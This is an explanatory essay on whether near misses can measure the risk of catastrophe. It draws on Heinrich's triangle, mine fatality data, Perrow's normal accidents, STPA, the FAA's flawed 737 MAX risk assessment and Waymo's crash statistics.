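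The weakness is that the one-in-10,000 figure is invented. If the true figure were one in a million, the 257 airports together would have a collision about every 150 years, and the official might reasonably do nothing. Estimating the true figure would require a model of how often pilots, controllers and warning systems fail together. In 2010, government auditors found that the FAA could not yet comprehensively model risk across the airspace, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*.

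A threshold also achieves little if crossing it only leads to a review. ARIA already had a threshold, and the 874 encounters that crossed it did not lead to the route being moved. A worrying estimate does not guarantee action either, as the FAA's handling of the Boeing 737 MAX after its first crash shows. The controllers' proposal needed someone with the authority to accept it and a duty to answer it, whether or not it included a probability.

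The NTSB has recommended an option between the two positions, in which the FAA would define close encounters objectively and publish a database of where they occur. Analysts could then compare encounter rates between places and over time without estimating the chance of a collision. The FAA could also require a senior official to respond in writing whenever a location exceeded a set rate. In February 2026 Homendy told senators that the FAA had begun to evaluate its data but still had no simple definition of a close call, according to FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame*. The Department of Transportation replied that the FAA had acted immediately on the NTSB's urgent recommendations and would consider the others.

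## The case that near misses do not measure catastrophe

A public database of close encounters would let analysts compare airports, but they would still not know how many encounters occur for each collision. Sceptics doubt that anyone can estimate this ratio for a catastrophe that has never happened. They argue that small accidents often have different causes from large ones, that the worst accidents come from combinations of events nobody has modelled, and that every near miss is also evidence that a barrier works.

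### Heinrich's triangle

In the 1930s the safety writer Herbert Heinrich studied about 50,000 workplace incidents. He concluded that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 incidents that hurt nobody. Safety managers draw these numbers as a triangle, with the major injury at the top.

Krause (2010), in *New Findings on Serious Injury and Fatality Prevention*, separates two claims in the triangle. The descriptive claim is that severe injuries are rarer than mild ones, which few people dispute. The predictive claim is that a company that cuts its minor injuries by 20% will also cut its major ones by 20%. An analyst who measures the risk of catastrophe by counting small failures has to assume something like the predictive claim.

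The total number of small failures does not measure the risk of catastrophe when the failures come from different hazards. Suppose a fuel depot has 300 minor incidents a year, of which 290 are slips and cuts and 10 are overfilled tanks. The managers buy better boots and gloves, which halves the slips and cuts, while careless scheduling doubles the overfills. The total falls from 300 to 165 even though the risk of an explosion has doubled.

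The evidence for the ratio itself is also weak. The safety consultant Fred Manuele pointed out that Heinrich changed the ratio in later editions without explaining why, according to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*. Nobody can check it, because Heinrich's original data are not available. Later researchers disagree about whether a stable ratio exists and whether minor and major accidents have the same causes.

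The largest test is by Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle*. They followed 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012 and asked whether a mine's incidents in one year predicted a death there in the next. American mines must report certain dangerous events even if nobody is hurt, including roof falls, explosions, floods, and fires that last more than 30 minutes. The table gives the average number of events per 200,000 hours worked, which is about 100 people working for a year. It also gives the factor by which one extra event multiplied the odds of a death the following year:

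| Event | Rate before a year with no death | Rate before a year with a death | Odds multiplied by | After adjusting for hours worked and other events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 0.03 | 0.05 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.70 | 3.62 | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 0.87 | 1.44 | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Dangerous event with no injury | 0.18 | 1.21 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

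After Yorio and Moore adjusted for mine size, the ordinary injuries in the middle of the triangle no longer predicted deaths, but disabling injuries and events that hurt nobody still did. Per hour worked, events that hurt nobody were almost seven times as common before a fatal year, while injuries with lost days were only about twice as common. Some of that difference probably comes from the type of mine, which the analysis did not adjust for. Almost half the sites were sand and gravel operations, which rarely have a roof that can fall.

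The effect of a single event was also tiny. A mine had a death in roughly one year in 300, and a 2% increase in the odds makes that about one in 294. The study does not prove that preventing the harmless events would prevent deaths, because a badly run mine may have more of both.

The same data show how much a ratio depends on the reporting rules. For every mine-year with a death there were about 220 reported injuries but only 33 reported events without injury, so the bottom of the triangle is narrower than the middle. The bottom would have been much wider if the law had required mines to report every stumble.

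### One in a hundred, applied to the world

The forum post *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses* uses an industrial ratio of accidents to near misses to estimate the risk of global catastrophes such as nuclear war and pandemics. It cites one estimate of 50 to 100 near misses per accident, and others of 300, 600 and 3,000. It uses 1 in 100 because the field with the most dangerous near misses would contribute most to the total. Assuming about one global near miss a year, or perhaps more, it estimates that a catastrophe will occur in the next 50 to 100 years.

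One commenter showed how little this calculation settles. The world spent about 44 of the previous 70 years in a cold war, so the commenter assumed 63 such years per century. One near miss a year and a ratio of 1 in 100 gave a 63% chance of nuclear winter per century, while one near miss a decade and a ratio of 1 in 3,000 gave 0.21%. The two answers differ 300-fold, and nothing in the record of near misses can decide between them. (The 63% is really an expected number of 0.63 catastrophes, which corresponds to a 47% chance of at least one.)

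The post also guesses that only one nuclear near miss in ten is publicly known, and puts the number of known ones between ten and a hundred. If 50 are known, then about 500 happened. If 1 in 100 near misses led to war, we would expect five nuclear wars, and the chance of none would be below 1%. The post concludes that we may live in an improbable world. It seems at least as likely that 1 in 100 is the wrong ratio for nuclear alerts. The absence of a war is weaker evidence than usual, because a war might have left few people to study the record, but that is no reason to trust a ratio taken from industrial accidents.

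Even within one industry, near misses differ too much for a single ratio to apply to all of them. The NRC's scores for the reactor events described earlier range from about 1 in a million to 1 in 170.

Near misses are easier to defend as a measure of catastrophe if analysts select them by their path and ignore how mild they were. *Near-miss management systems and observability-in-depth* (Gnoni and Saleh, 2017) treats a near miss as an accident sequence that stopped shortly before its end, and which therefore shares most of the accident's causes. Under this definition, a roof fall in an empty tunnel is a near miss for a fatal roof fall but a twisted ankle is not, which fits the results from the mines. But analysts can apply the definition only if they know which paths lead to a catastrophe.

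### Accidents that nobody modelled

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will inevitably have accidents that their operators cannot understand as they happen. As Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) summarise the theory in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, these systems have complex interactions, so their parts affect one another in unexpected ways. They are also tightly coupled, so trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can intervene. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, although they may be rare.

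Reorganising the system does not easily solve the problem. Giving local staff more freedom to act loosens the coupling but makes the system more complex, while central control makes it simpler but tightens the coupling. Extra instruments can also add to the confusion, as they did at Three Mile Island, where two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings.

If Perrow is right, the rate formula leaves out the most important accidents, because they come from combinations that nobody listed.

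The main reply comes from researchers who study organisations that have run hazardous operations for long periods without a major accident. These organisations make safety a priority, train constantly, often in simulations, and keep backups for important equipment. They also let local staff make decisions while holding everyone to the same goals, which partly avoids Perrow's dilemma.

Williams and Yampolskiy describe an attempt by Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile the two views by considering time. Given long enough, the weaknesses in every layer of protection will line up and an accident will follow. But if that takes 10,000 years and the plant closes after 40, then, as Shrivastava and colleagues put it, "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes". The dispute is then about rates again, which near-miss analysts are trying to estimate.

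In their account, a good safety record also makes people complacent, and staff gradually abandon the written procedures for quicker ones. The change does no visible harm until an emergency requires everyone to work closely together, and by then they are out of practice. A barrier that kept every near miss of the past ten years from becoming an accident may therefore be less reliable now than it was for most of that time.

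It is unclear how often large accidents are "normal" in Perrow's sense. Space Insider's *Navigating Organizational Pressures Could Reduce Future Spaceflight Accidents, Study Suggests* describes a review of NASA's four major accidents in human spaceflight, which found that only Apollo 13 met his criteria. The other three were the Apollo 1 fire and the losses of the shuttles Challenger and Columbia. Gnoni and Saleh note that investigators found repeated precursors before both shuttle accidents, and that NASA had failed to recognise how serious these warnings were. However, four accidents at one agency are too few to generalise from.

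### When every part works

The engineer Nancy Leveson argues that an accident can come from interactions between parts that all work as their designers intended.

Suppose a fuel tank's alarm sounds ten minutes before the tank would overflow at the normal filling rate, and its valve takes seven minutes to close. Two depots each check the gauge, see room for one delivery, and start pumping. Fuel arrives at twice the normal rate, so the alarm sounds only five minutes before the tank overflows. The valve starts to close at once but finishes two minutes too late. The gauge, alarm, valve and both depots have worked correctly. A calculation that multiplies the chance of a wrong delivery by the chance that the alarm or valve fails would count this overflow as a case in which the barriers worked.

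Williams and Yampolskiy give an example from the 1970s and 1980s, when engineers introduced controllers that adjusted their own settings. A controller of this kind could run steadily for a long time, suddenly begin to swing back and forth, and then settle down again. Steady operation gave it too little varied input to estimate its settings correctly, so they drifted until the swings began. The swings supplied the missing information, and the controller recovered. A long steady run was therefore not evidence that the controller was safe.

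Leveson's alternative to counting failures is a method called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes in four steps. For the fuel tank, they would go roughly as follows:

1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent, such as an explosion, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a tank receiving more fuel than it can hold.
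2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, including the commands each controller gives and the feedback it receives.
3. They ask how each command could become unsafe. Somebody might fail to give the command to close the valve, give it when closing the valve does harm, give it too late, or cancel it too soon.
4. They work out how each unsafe command could come about. The command to close the valve could come too late because neither depot knew about the other's delivery.

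The depots could then agree to reserve space in the tank before pumping, without waiting for an overflow. At Google, two engineers spent five months working part-time on a pilot study of STPA. The company reported that the defects they found, if known earlier, "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is impressive for so little work, but the company made this judgement after the incidents had happened.

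STPA produces a list of dangerous scenarios without their probabilities. The depots can use the list to decide what to fix, but not to estimate whether the tank will overflow once in 40 years or once in 4,000. Analysts can also leave a controller or a connection out of the diagram, just as they can leave a branch out of an event tree.

Near misses help find such omissions. The two-depot delivery might first happen when the tank is half empty, and an operator who investigated it would discover a path that no model included, as happened with many nuclear precursors.

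Analysts can also estimate the chance that the next near miss will be of a new kind. The statistician I. J. Good published a rule for this in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. It estimates the chance as the share of near misses so far that are the only ones of their kind. If 12 of 100 near misses are one-offs, the chance is about 12%. A high figure is a good reason to distrust a calculated accident rate. But the rule doesn't estimate how dangerous the new kinds will be, and a catastrophe could still come from a path that has never produced a near miss.

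### Danger arose, but the barrier held

Even when analysts know the path from a near miss to a catastrophe, the near miss is ambiguous evidence of risk. It suggests that danger arises more often than they assumed, but also that the barrier that stopped it is more reliable.

Suppose a system gets into a dangerous state $n$ times in $T$ years, and the same barrier prevents a catastrophe every time. The analyst does not know the probability $q$ that the barrier fails, and starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $n$ successes and no failures, the average value of $q$ is

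$$\frac{\int_0^1 q\,(1-q)^n\,dq}{\int_0^1 (1-q)^n\,dq} = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

Multiplying this by the yearly rate of dangerous states, $n/T$, gives the estimated rate of catastrophe:

$$\hat\lambda_C = \frac{n}{T} \times \frac{1}{n+2}$$

The table shows the result for ten years of operation. The last column is for a barrier that has also passed 1,000 separate tests without a failure, which makes the estimate of $q$ equal to $1/(n + 1{,}002)$.

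| Near misses in ten years | Estimated chance that the barrier fails | Catastrophes per year, from near misses alone | Catastrophes per year, with 1,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.033 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.0010 |
| 100 | 0.0098 | 0.098 | 0.0091 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.100 | 0.050 |

Without the tests, going from 10 near misses to 100 raises the estimate only from 0.083 to 0.098 a year. Danger arises ten times as often, but the barrier appears less than one-eighth as likely to fail, so the two effects almost cancel. As $n$ grows, the estimate approaches $1/T$, or one catastrophe in ten years.

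The upper bound behaves the same way. If an analyst treats the rate of dangerous states as known, the 95% upper bound on the rate of catastrophe is 0.24 a year after 10 near misses and 0.29 after 100. As the number of near misses grows, the bound approaches $3/T$, which is what the analyst would get from ten years without a catastrophe and no near-miss data.

With 1,000 clean tests, an operator with 100 near misses has about nine times the estimated risk of an operator with 10, because the near misses now mainly measure how often danger arises and the tests measure how well the barrier works. The tests also make both estimates much lower. The sceptics are therefore right that a count of successful rescues is weak evidence of risk by itself, but it can be useful alongside other evidence.

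Gnoni and Saleh similarly argue that near-miss reports should be used alongside inspections and continuous monitoring of equipment. Their example is a broken emergency power supply at a nuclear plant. It does no harm until the main supply fails, so no near miss will reveal it before then, but an inspection can.

The calculation also understates the information in near misses where one of several barriers failed, since these include barrier failures as well as successes.

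The reply depends on tests that resemble real emergencies. The valve on the fuel tank could close on time in 1,000 tests at the normal filling rate and still be too slow when two depots pump at once. People are harder to test. In the Cold War incidents that *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses* describes, the last barrier was sometimes one officer who refused to launch a weapon, and nobody can put such an officer through 1,000 trials in which the war seems real.

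### Taking luck for success

Some near misses involve no barrier at all. In medicine, the National Academies' *Patient Safety* (2004) counts an error as a near miss even if only chance prevented the harm. A nurse who checks every label will probably catch the next mistake too, but the fact that one patient tolerated the wrong drug doesn't show that the next one will. People should therefore worry more about a lucky escape than about an error that was caught, but experiments suggest that they often treat the lucky escape as a success.

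Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager in a story that ended in success, failure, or a near miss, in which luck helped to avert failure. Participants gave the manager similar ratings for the near miss and the success, and significantly different ones for the failure. If an organisation judges its managers this way, one who gambles recklessly and gets lucky will look as good as one who was careful.

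In a second set of studies, participants made the risky decision themselves. Dillon and Tinsley's online supplement shows the screens where participants entered a vehicle's daily operations and could look up estimates of damage to its wheels. In one experiment, two groups saw data on failures, but only one also read a final paragraph about near misses. Across these studies, people with near-miss information tended to choose the riskier option.

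Some reassurance would be rational, since the barrier calculation also lowers $q$ after every success. But the effect should be small for anyone who already has good data. One more safe outcome should change an estimate based on 100 earlier trials by only about 1%. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation and concluded that participants felt safer without necessarily believing that failure had become less probable. They speculate that the feeling comes from association and the probability estimate from deliberate reasoning.

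Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes the same pattern in studies of natural disasters by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin. People who had narrowly escaped flood damage chose less insurance than people who had not, and some chose none. Those who had escaped an earlier disaster by chance were also less willing to evacuate before a hurricane. Experts in risk analysis and natural disasters made the same choices as the general public. Participants were answering study questions, so their choices may not match what people do when a real storm approaches.

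Near misses reassure some people but not others. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses* explains that people can see the same event as "resilient", because somebody prevented the accident, or as "vulnerable", because only luck prevented it. Which view someone takes depends partly on the person. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a questionnaire, developed with 298 respondents, that measures how readily someone sees near misses as vulnerable. The scores predicted how people responded to a fictional near-disaster.

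Many of the numbers in these estimates come from people, who may be influenced by how an event ended. Staff who regard a lucky escape as a success have little reason to report it, which lowers the near-miss count $n$. Experts judging how well a crew or a backup system would have coped may be too generous if they know that everything ended well. An organisation can reduce this bias in expert judgements by asking people who have not yet heard how the event ended.

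## A tested estimate for flight-control software

Regulators can seldom check a judgement about how a crew will cope with a fault, but the Boeing 737 MAX is one case where they can. After a MAX crashed in October 2018, the FAA estimated how many more crashes the same fault would cause, and another MAX crashed 97 days after that estimate.

### MCAS and its single sensor

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and at steep nose-up angles they tend to push the nose up further, towards a stall. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushes the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing on the tail. MCAS has a very narrow purpose, but it activates without a command from the pilots.

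Boeing's safety review of November 2018, which the U.S. House of Representatives (2020) published with the record of a hearing, explains how MCAS worked. The aircraft has a sensor on each side of the nose that measures the angle at which the wing meets the air, but MCAS read only one of them on any flight. If that reading was too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, which took about nine seconds. The pilots could interrupt it with their trim switches, but it would start again five seconds after they let go. After several cycles, pulling back on the control column might no longer be enough to raise the nose. The pilots could stop MCAS for good only by cutting off power to the stabiliser motor.

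A false reading could also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, make the column heavier to pull and bring up a message that the speed readings disagreed. The software did what its designers intended, so the crew was the only barrier between one bad sensor and a crash. Boeing officials defended this arrangement to the American Airlines pilots' union in November 2018, although the company had not told those pilots that MCAS existed. According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the officials said that the "function and trained pilot are part of the system".

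### The flight that survived

On 28 October 2018, MCAS repeatedly pushed down the nose of a Lion Air MAX flying from Bali to Jakarta. The crew, who had an extra pilot with them in the cockpit, cut off power to the stabiliser motor, trimmed the aircraft by hand and landed safely. Satcom Guru (2019), an engineer's blog, argues that the stall warning and the normal movements of the trim system made the malfunction hard to recognise, on this flight and on the two that later crashed.

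Indonesia's accident investigators found that the captain recorded a warning light and speed and altitude readings that disagreed in the maintenance log, but not the stall warning or the use of the cutoff switches. Mechanics worked on the recorded faults and released the aircraft. The next morning it took off as Lion Air flight 610 with the same bad sensor and crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

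Even if only one crew in 100 would have failed, a nuclear analyst would have scored the earlier flight at 1 in 100, ten times the NRC's threshold for a "significant" precursor. But the analyst would have needed a full report to score the flight, and there was only one night to act on the result.

### The December 2018 assessment

On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive that reminded pilots how to stop an unwanted stabiliser movement but did not mention MCAS. On 3 December it completed a calculation with its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). For a random fault, TARAM multiplies the expected number of malfunctions by the probability that each one ends in deaths, much as the rate formula does.

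The FAA assumed that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft and, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), that 99 of 100 crews would follow the directive and react within 10 seconds. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* reports that the resulting estimate was 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix MCAS. That is about 190 deaths per crash, because the FAA assumed that everyone on board would die, along with five people on the ground for every 100 in the aircraft. The estimate of 15.4 crashes was 770 times the FAA's guideline of 0.02 for uncorrected risk.

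On 10 March 2019, MCAS pushed down the nose of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 after another false sensor reading, and all 157 people on board died.

### Comparing the estimate with the record

The FAA did not publish a probability for those 97 days, but its figures imply one. Press accounts put the life of the fleet at 45 years, which gives a rate of 15.4/(4,800 × 45), or about $7 \times 10^{-5}$ crashes per aircraft-year. The House Transportation Committee puts the life at 30 years, which would raise the rate by half.

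The same committee reports that Boeing delivered nearly 150 aircraft between the two crashes, for a total of 387. The fleet therefore had about 240 aircraft at the first crash, and averaged about 330 between 3 December and 10 March. That is 88 aircraft-years, which gives a 0.6% chance of a crash over the period. Even with 400 aircraft for the whole period, the chance would have been below 1%.

A much cruder estimate uses only the first crash. Airlines had flown the MAX for 17 months by then. If the fleet grew steadily from zero to 240 aircraft, it had accumulated about 170 aircraft-years. Deliveries probably sped up over that time, which would make the true exposure smaller and the crash rate higher.

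| | FAA's assessment | One crash in 170 aircraft-years |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per aircraft-year | 0.00007 | 0.006 |
| Chance of a crash from 3 December to 10 March | 0.6% | 40% |

The crude rate is about 80 times higher but very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.00015 to 0.033 crashes per aircraft-year. It is probably too high, because people make this calculation only for aircraft that have crashed early. It also does not account for the directive, which could have made crews more likely to recover.

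The second crash is a fairer test because the FAA had written down its estimate before it happened. One crash in those 97 days was about 50 times as likely at the crude rate as at the FAA's. If an analyst believed in December that the FAA's rate was ten times as likely to be right as the crude rate, then after the second crash the analyst should have believed the crude rate was about five times as likely to be right as the FAA's.

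Two crashes in about 280 aircraft-years are consistent with a true rate anywhere from one crash per 39 aircraft-years to one per 1,160. Even the lowest rate in that range is 12 times the FAA's estimate, or eight times if the fleet's life was 30 years. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* gives industry officials' unofficial figures of roughly two crashes per million flights for the MAX, compared with one per 10 million for the previous 737.

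### Which input was wrong

Only one of the estimate's two main parts appears to have been badly wrong. If the calculation treated the crew as the only barrier, 15.4 crashes at one crew failure per 100 malfunctions implies 1,540 malfunctions, or one every 140 aircraft-years. By 10 March there had been two faulty sensors in about 280 aircraft-years, which is the same rate. With only two events, the closeness of the match is partly luck, but it suggests that the FAA had the frequency of malfunctions about right.

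The assumption that crews would fail only once in 100 times fit the record much worse. MCAS is known to have malfunctioned on three airline flights, and two of them crashed. With a 1-in-100 failure rate, two or more crashes would occur in about one of every 3,400 sets of three malfunctions. That comparison is slightly unfair, because the first two crews flew before the directive and the first crash was the reason for the assessment. Only the Ethiopian flight tests the assumption as the FAA made it, and the assumption gave that crew a 1% chance of failing. From that flight alone, the 95% lower bound on the chance of failure is 5%, so the true figure could be 10% or 90%.

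In the next table, the implied rate of malfunctions stays the same and only the chance that a crew fails varies. The last column assumes that the fleet would have grown to 560 aircraft by July 2019, when the FAA expected a fix. Boeing used that fleet size in its risk worksheet.

| Crews that fail | Crashes over the fleet's life | Chance of a crash by 10 March | Chance of a crash by July 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
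| 1 in 100 | 15.4 | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 6% | 16% |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 27% | 58% |

Boeing had evidence that the first row was too optimistic. In a simulator in late 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, and described the result as "catastrophic". By the FAA's 10-second standard, this pilot would have been one of the failures that were supposed to be rare. Under FAA guidance, pilots should react to a runaway stabiliser in four seconds. Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents, but told the House Transportation Committee that it could find no record of sharing it with the FAA.

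The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examined the related assumptions that Boeing made when it designed the aircraft. The NTSB was concerned that the crews in both accidents had not reacted as Boeing assumed, and pointed to the effect of several alarms at once. Pilots who practise a runaway stabiliser in a simulator usually know what the problem is, but the Lion Air and Ethiopian crews had to work it out while a stall warning shook the controls.

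### The National Academies' review

Congress later required an independent review of TARAM. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) made 13 recommendations and noted that the FAA had only one recognised expert in the method.

The review found that TARAM had no proper way to estimate human error, which is its most relevant finding for the MAX. FAA staff told the reviewers that they relied on the subjective judgement of test pilots, with some simulator data when needed. Test pilots are a poor guide to ordinary crews because they are unusually skilled and expect things to go wrong. The National Academies describe methods from nuclear power that start with measured error rates for simple tasks and adjust them for training, fatigue and stress. Such a method would have made analysts consider the alarms and the fact that pilots had never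 heard of MCAS, though it might still have produced the wrong number.

Other inputs were weak too. The National Academies found that the handbook often did not specify which data to use, and that nobody had documented how the FAA calculated the share of people killed in each type of accident. Manufacturers largely decided what design data to share. Better access would have mattered here because the most informative test of a pilot's response was in Boeing's files.

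The reviewers also wanted the FAA to connect TARAM to the fault trees that manufacturers prepare when they certify an aircraft. A fault tree starts from a failure and works back to the combinations of component faults that could cause it. Connecting these trees to TARAM could reveal missing failure paths and replace some guesses with calculations.

For MCAS, though, the design analysis had the same gap. In a presentation to the FAA on 17 December 2018, Boeing acknowledged that its engineers had identified false data from one sensor as a possible failure but had not analysed it in their assessment of single and multiple failures. They had finished that assessment before they changed MCAS during flight tests, and did not repeat it. They had also judged repeated activations to be no worse than a single one. A link to these documents would have helped only if somebody had noticed the missing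 analysis.

TARAM also had no documented method for calculating the probability of software errors. The National Academies discuss several methods from nuclear power and spaceflight, but think all of them need more research. Some estimate failure rates from large numbers of tests, but the tests may not resemble real operation. Testing whether MCAS followed its specification would have been especially uninformative, because the specification itself was flawed.

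Finally, TARAM produced single numbers without a formal range of uncertainty. In the reviewers' example, an analyst sees one failure in 100,000 flight hours, or 10 per million. The 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 1 to 47 per million, and there is a 26% chance that the true rate is at least double the observed one. The FAA seems to have estimated the fault rate well for MCAS, so a range for the crew's chance of failure would have been more useful. The FAA has since drafted a new policy and handbook to replace those of 2011.

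### The decision to keep flying

The FAA's estimate was wrong, but the decision to let the MAX keep flying was a separate matter. The FAA had already concluded that the fault was unsafe and that Boeing had to redesign MCAS, but it let flights continue because it judged the risk in the meantime to be low enough. According to FlightGlobal, Steve Dickson, who became FAA administrator in August 2019, said the assessment was meant to determine how quickly to require the fix.

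The House Transportation Committee described the estimate as one fatal crash every two years. That is the average over 30 years, and most of the crashes would have come after the fleet had grown to thousands of aircraft. With fewer than 400 aircraft, the FAA's figures imply about one crash in 36 years. Assuming 2,000 flights per aircraft each year, the fault added one crash per 28 million flights, about a third of the previous 737's total crash rate. On the FAA's own numbers, the decision was therefore less reckless than the figure of 15 crashes suggests.

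The FAA's decision to keep the aircraft flying was still hard to defend. By those numbers, there was a 1.7% chance that a known fault would cause a crash before July, killing about 190 people, and the FAA could have prevented this by grounding the aircraft. Boeing also kept delivering new aircraft, which increased the exposure. The 1.7% also depended on an untested judgement about how often crews would fail to handle the fault. If one crew in ten failed, the chance of a crash rose to 16%, so the FAA could have seen that its decision depended heavily on this judgement, even without knowing the true failure rate.

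It is unclear whether senior officials considered any of this. The FAA would not tell the House Transportation Committee who had known of the assessment, and its head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, said he was not familiar with the details. In February 2019, he and other FAA officials described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off". The FAA completed another assessment on 12 March, two days after the second crash, and grounded the MAX the next day.

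## Driverless cars and automated trading

The 737 MAX had flown for only about 280 aircraft-years when the FAA grounded it, so there was little data to check the estimate against. Driverless cars have a much longer record. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, publishes its mileage and its crashes by severity, so anyone can test whether the milder crashes predict the serious ones. Automated trading produces even more small failures, but it is less clear which larger failures they are precursors of.

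### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Six months earlier the total was 170.7 million, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), so more than a third of those miles were driven in the first half of 2026.

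Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers on ordinary streets in the same counties, and adjusts the human rates to reflect the areas where its cars drive most. The counts below follow from its published percentages:

| Outcome of crash | Human rate per million miles | Waymo rate per million miles | Crashes expected from human drivers over the same distance | Waymo's crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
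| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 1,024 | 183 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 437 | 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 58 | 3 |

These figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault. They exclude freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for a comparison. The human injury rate is adjusted upward for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. The other two human rates are not adjusted, so they are probably too low.

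Waymo's own researchers did much of the published work on this question. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of their peer-reviewed papers. After 7.1 million miles, Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 80% below the human rate. A later paper extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of 25.3 million miles, which found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent car models.

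The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, estimates in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that only 22% of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles were serious enough that a human driver would have reported them to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million miles.

### Why deaths are still hard to estimate

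In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were safer than human drivers. The figure comes from the $3/n$ rule, since 3 divided by the American road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles is 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have needed more than twelve years to cover that distance.

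Waymo has almost covered that distance, but it does not publish a separate death rate because it considers the mileage too low for a statistically significant result. At most three of its crashes were fatal, the three in its most severe category. If all three were, the 95% interval for its rate of fatal crashes would be 0.2 to 3.2 per 100 million miles. If none were, it would be 0 to 1.4. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the national rate for human drivers at 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014, which overlaps with both intervals. The national rate is a rough benchmark, because it includes freeways and country roads.

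If Waymo's true death rate were a fifth of the human rate, 600 million miles of driving would give about an 85% chance of showing a statistically significant difference. At its early 2026 pace, Waymo would reach that distance in early 2028. Measuring its death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate and 44 billion at a fifth of it.

The cars also change as they accumulate miles. In an example on Waymo's page from an earlier stage, its cars had been in 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles. At that rate, they would have been in about 96 more over the next 200 million miles, but they were in about 46. Better software could explain the drop, although Waymo also expanded to different streets and may have changed how it counts crashes. A death rate estimated from all 271 million miles would likewise be an average across many software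 versions, most of which Waymo no longer uses.

### Do injury crashes predict serious ones?

Waymo's benchmark for human drivers has one serious crash for every 18 injury crashes. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have included about ten serious ones. There were three, and the chance of three or fewer when ten are expected is about 1%.

The estimate based on injury crashes was therefore right that serious crashes would be rare, but it was three times too high, probably because Waymo's cars have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. Rear-end collisions make up about 17% of the human injury crashes but 48% of Waymo's. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404, and two injury crashes that involved no other road user, compared with an expected 72. Many of its remaining crashes are probably low-speed bumps, which seldom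 injure anyone badly.

Some of the gap may come from missing data. Waymo counts a crash as serious only when it has a police report that describes the crash as serious, and seven missing reports of serious crashes would close the gap.

The human ratio was too pessimistic for Waymo, but it could be far too optimistic for another system. A car that avoided every minor crash but occasionally drove through a red light at full speed would cause far more deaths than an estimate based on its minor crashes. Heinrich's triangle has the same weakness, since it also relates serious accidents to minor ones by a fixed ratio.

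### What the federal rule collects

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021. The current rule took effect in June 2025. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a company must report a crash within five days if its automated driving system was on within 30 seconds of the impact and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, struck a pedestrian or cyclist, or left a vehicle needing a tow. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds \$1,000, if the automated car hit something, or if no other vehicle was involved.

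These reports alone are not enough to calculate a crash rate. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* notes that companies do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far they drive them. The IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because only Waymo's mileage was available. The 2025 version of the order also stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes in which another vehicle hit a stationary automated car, so a fall in reports after the change may not mean safer driving.

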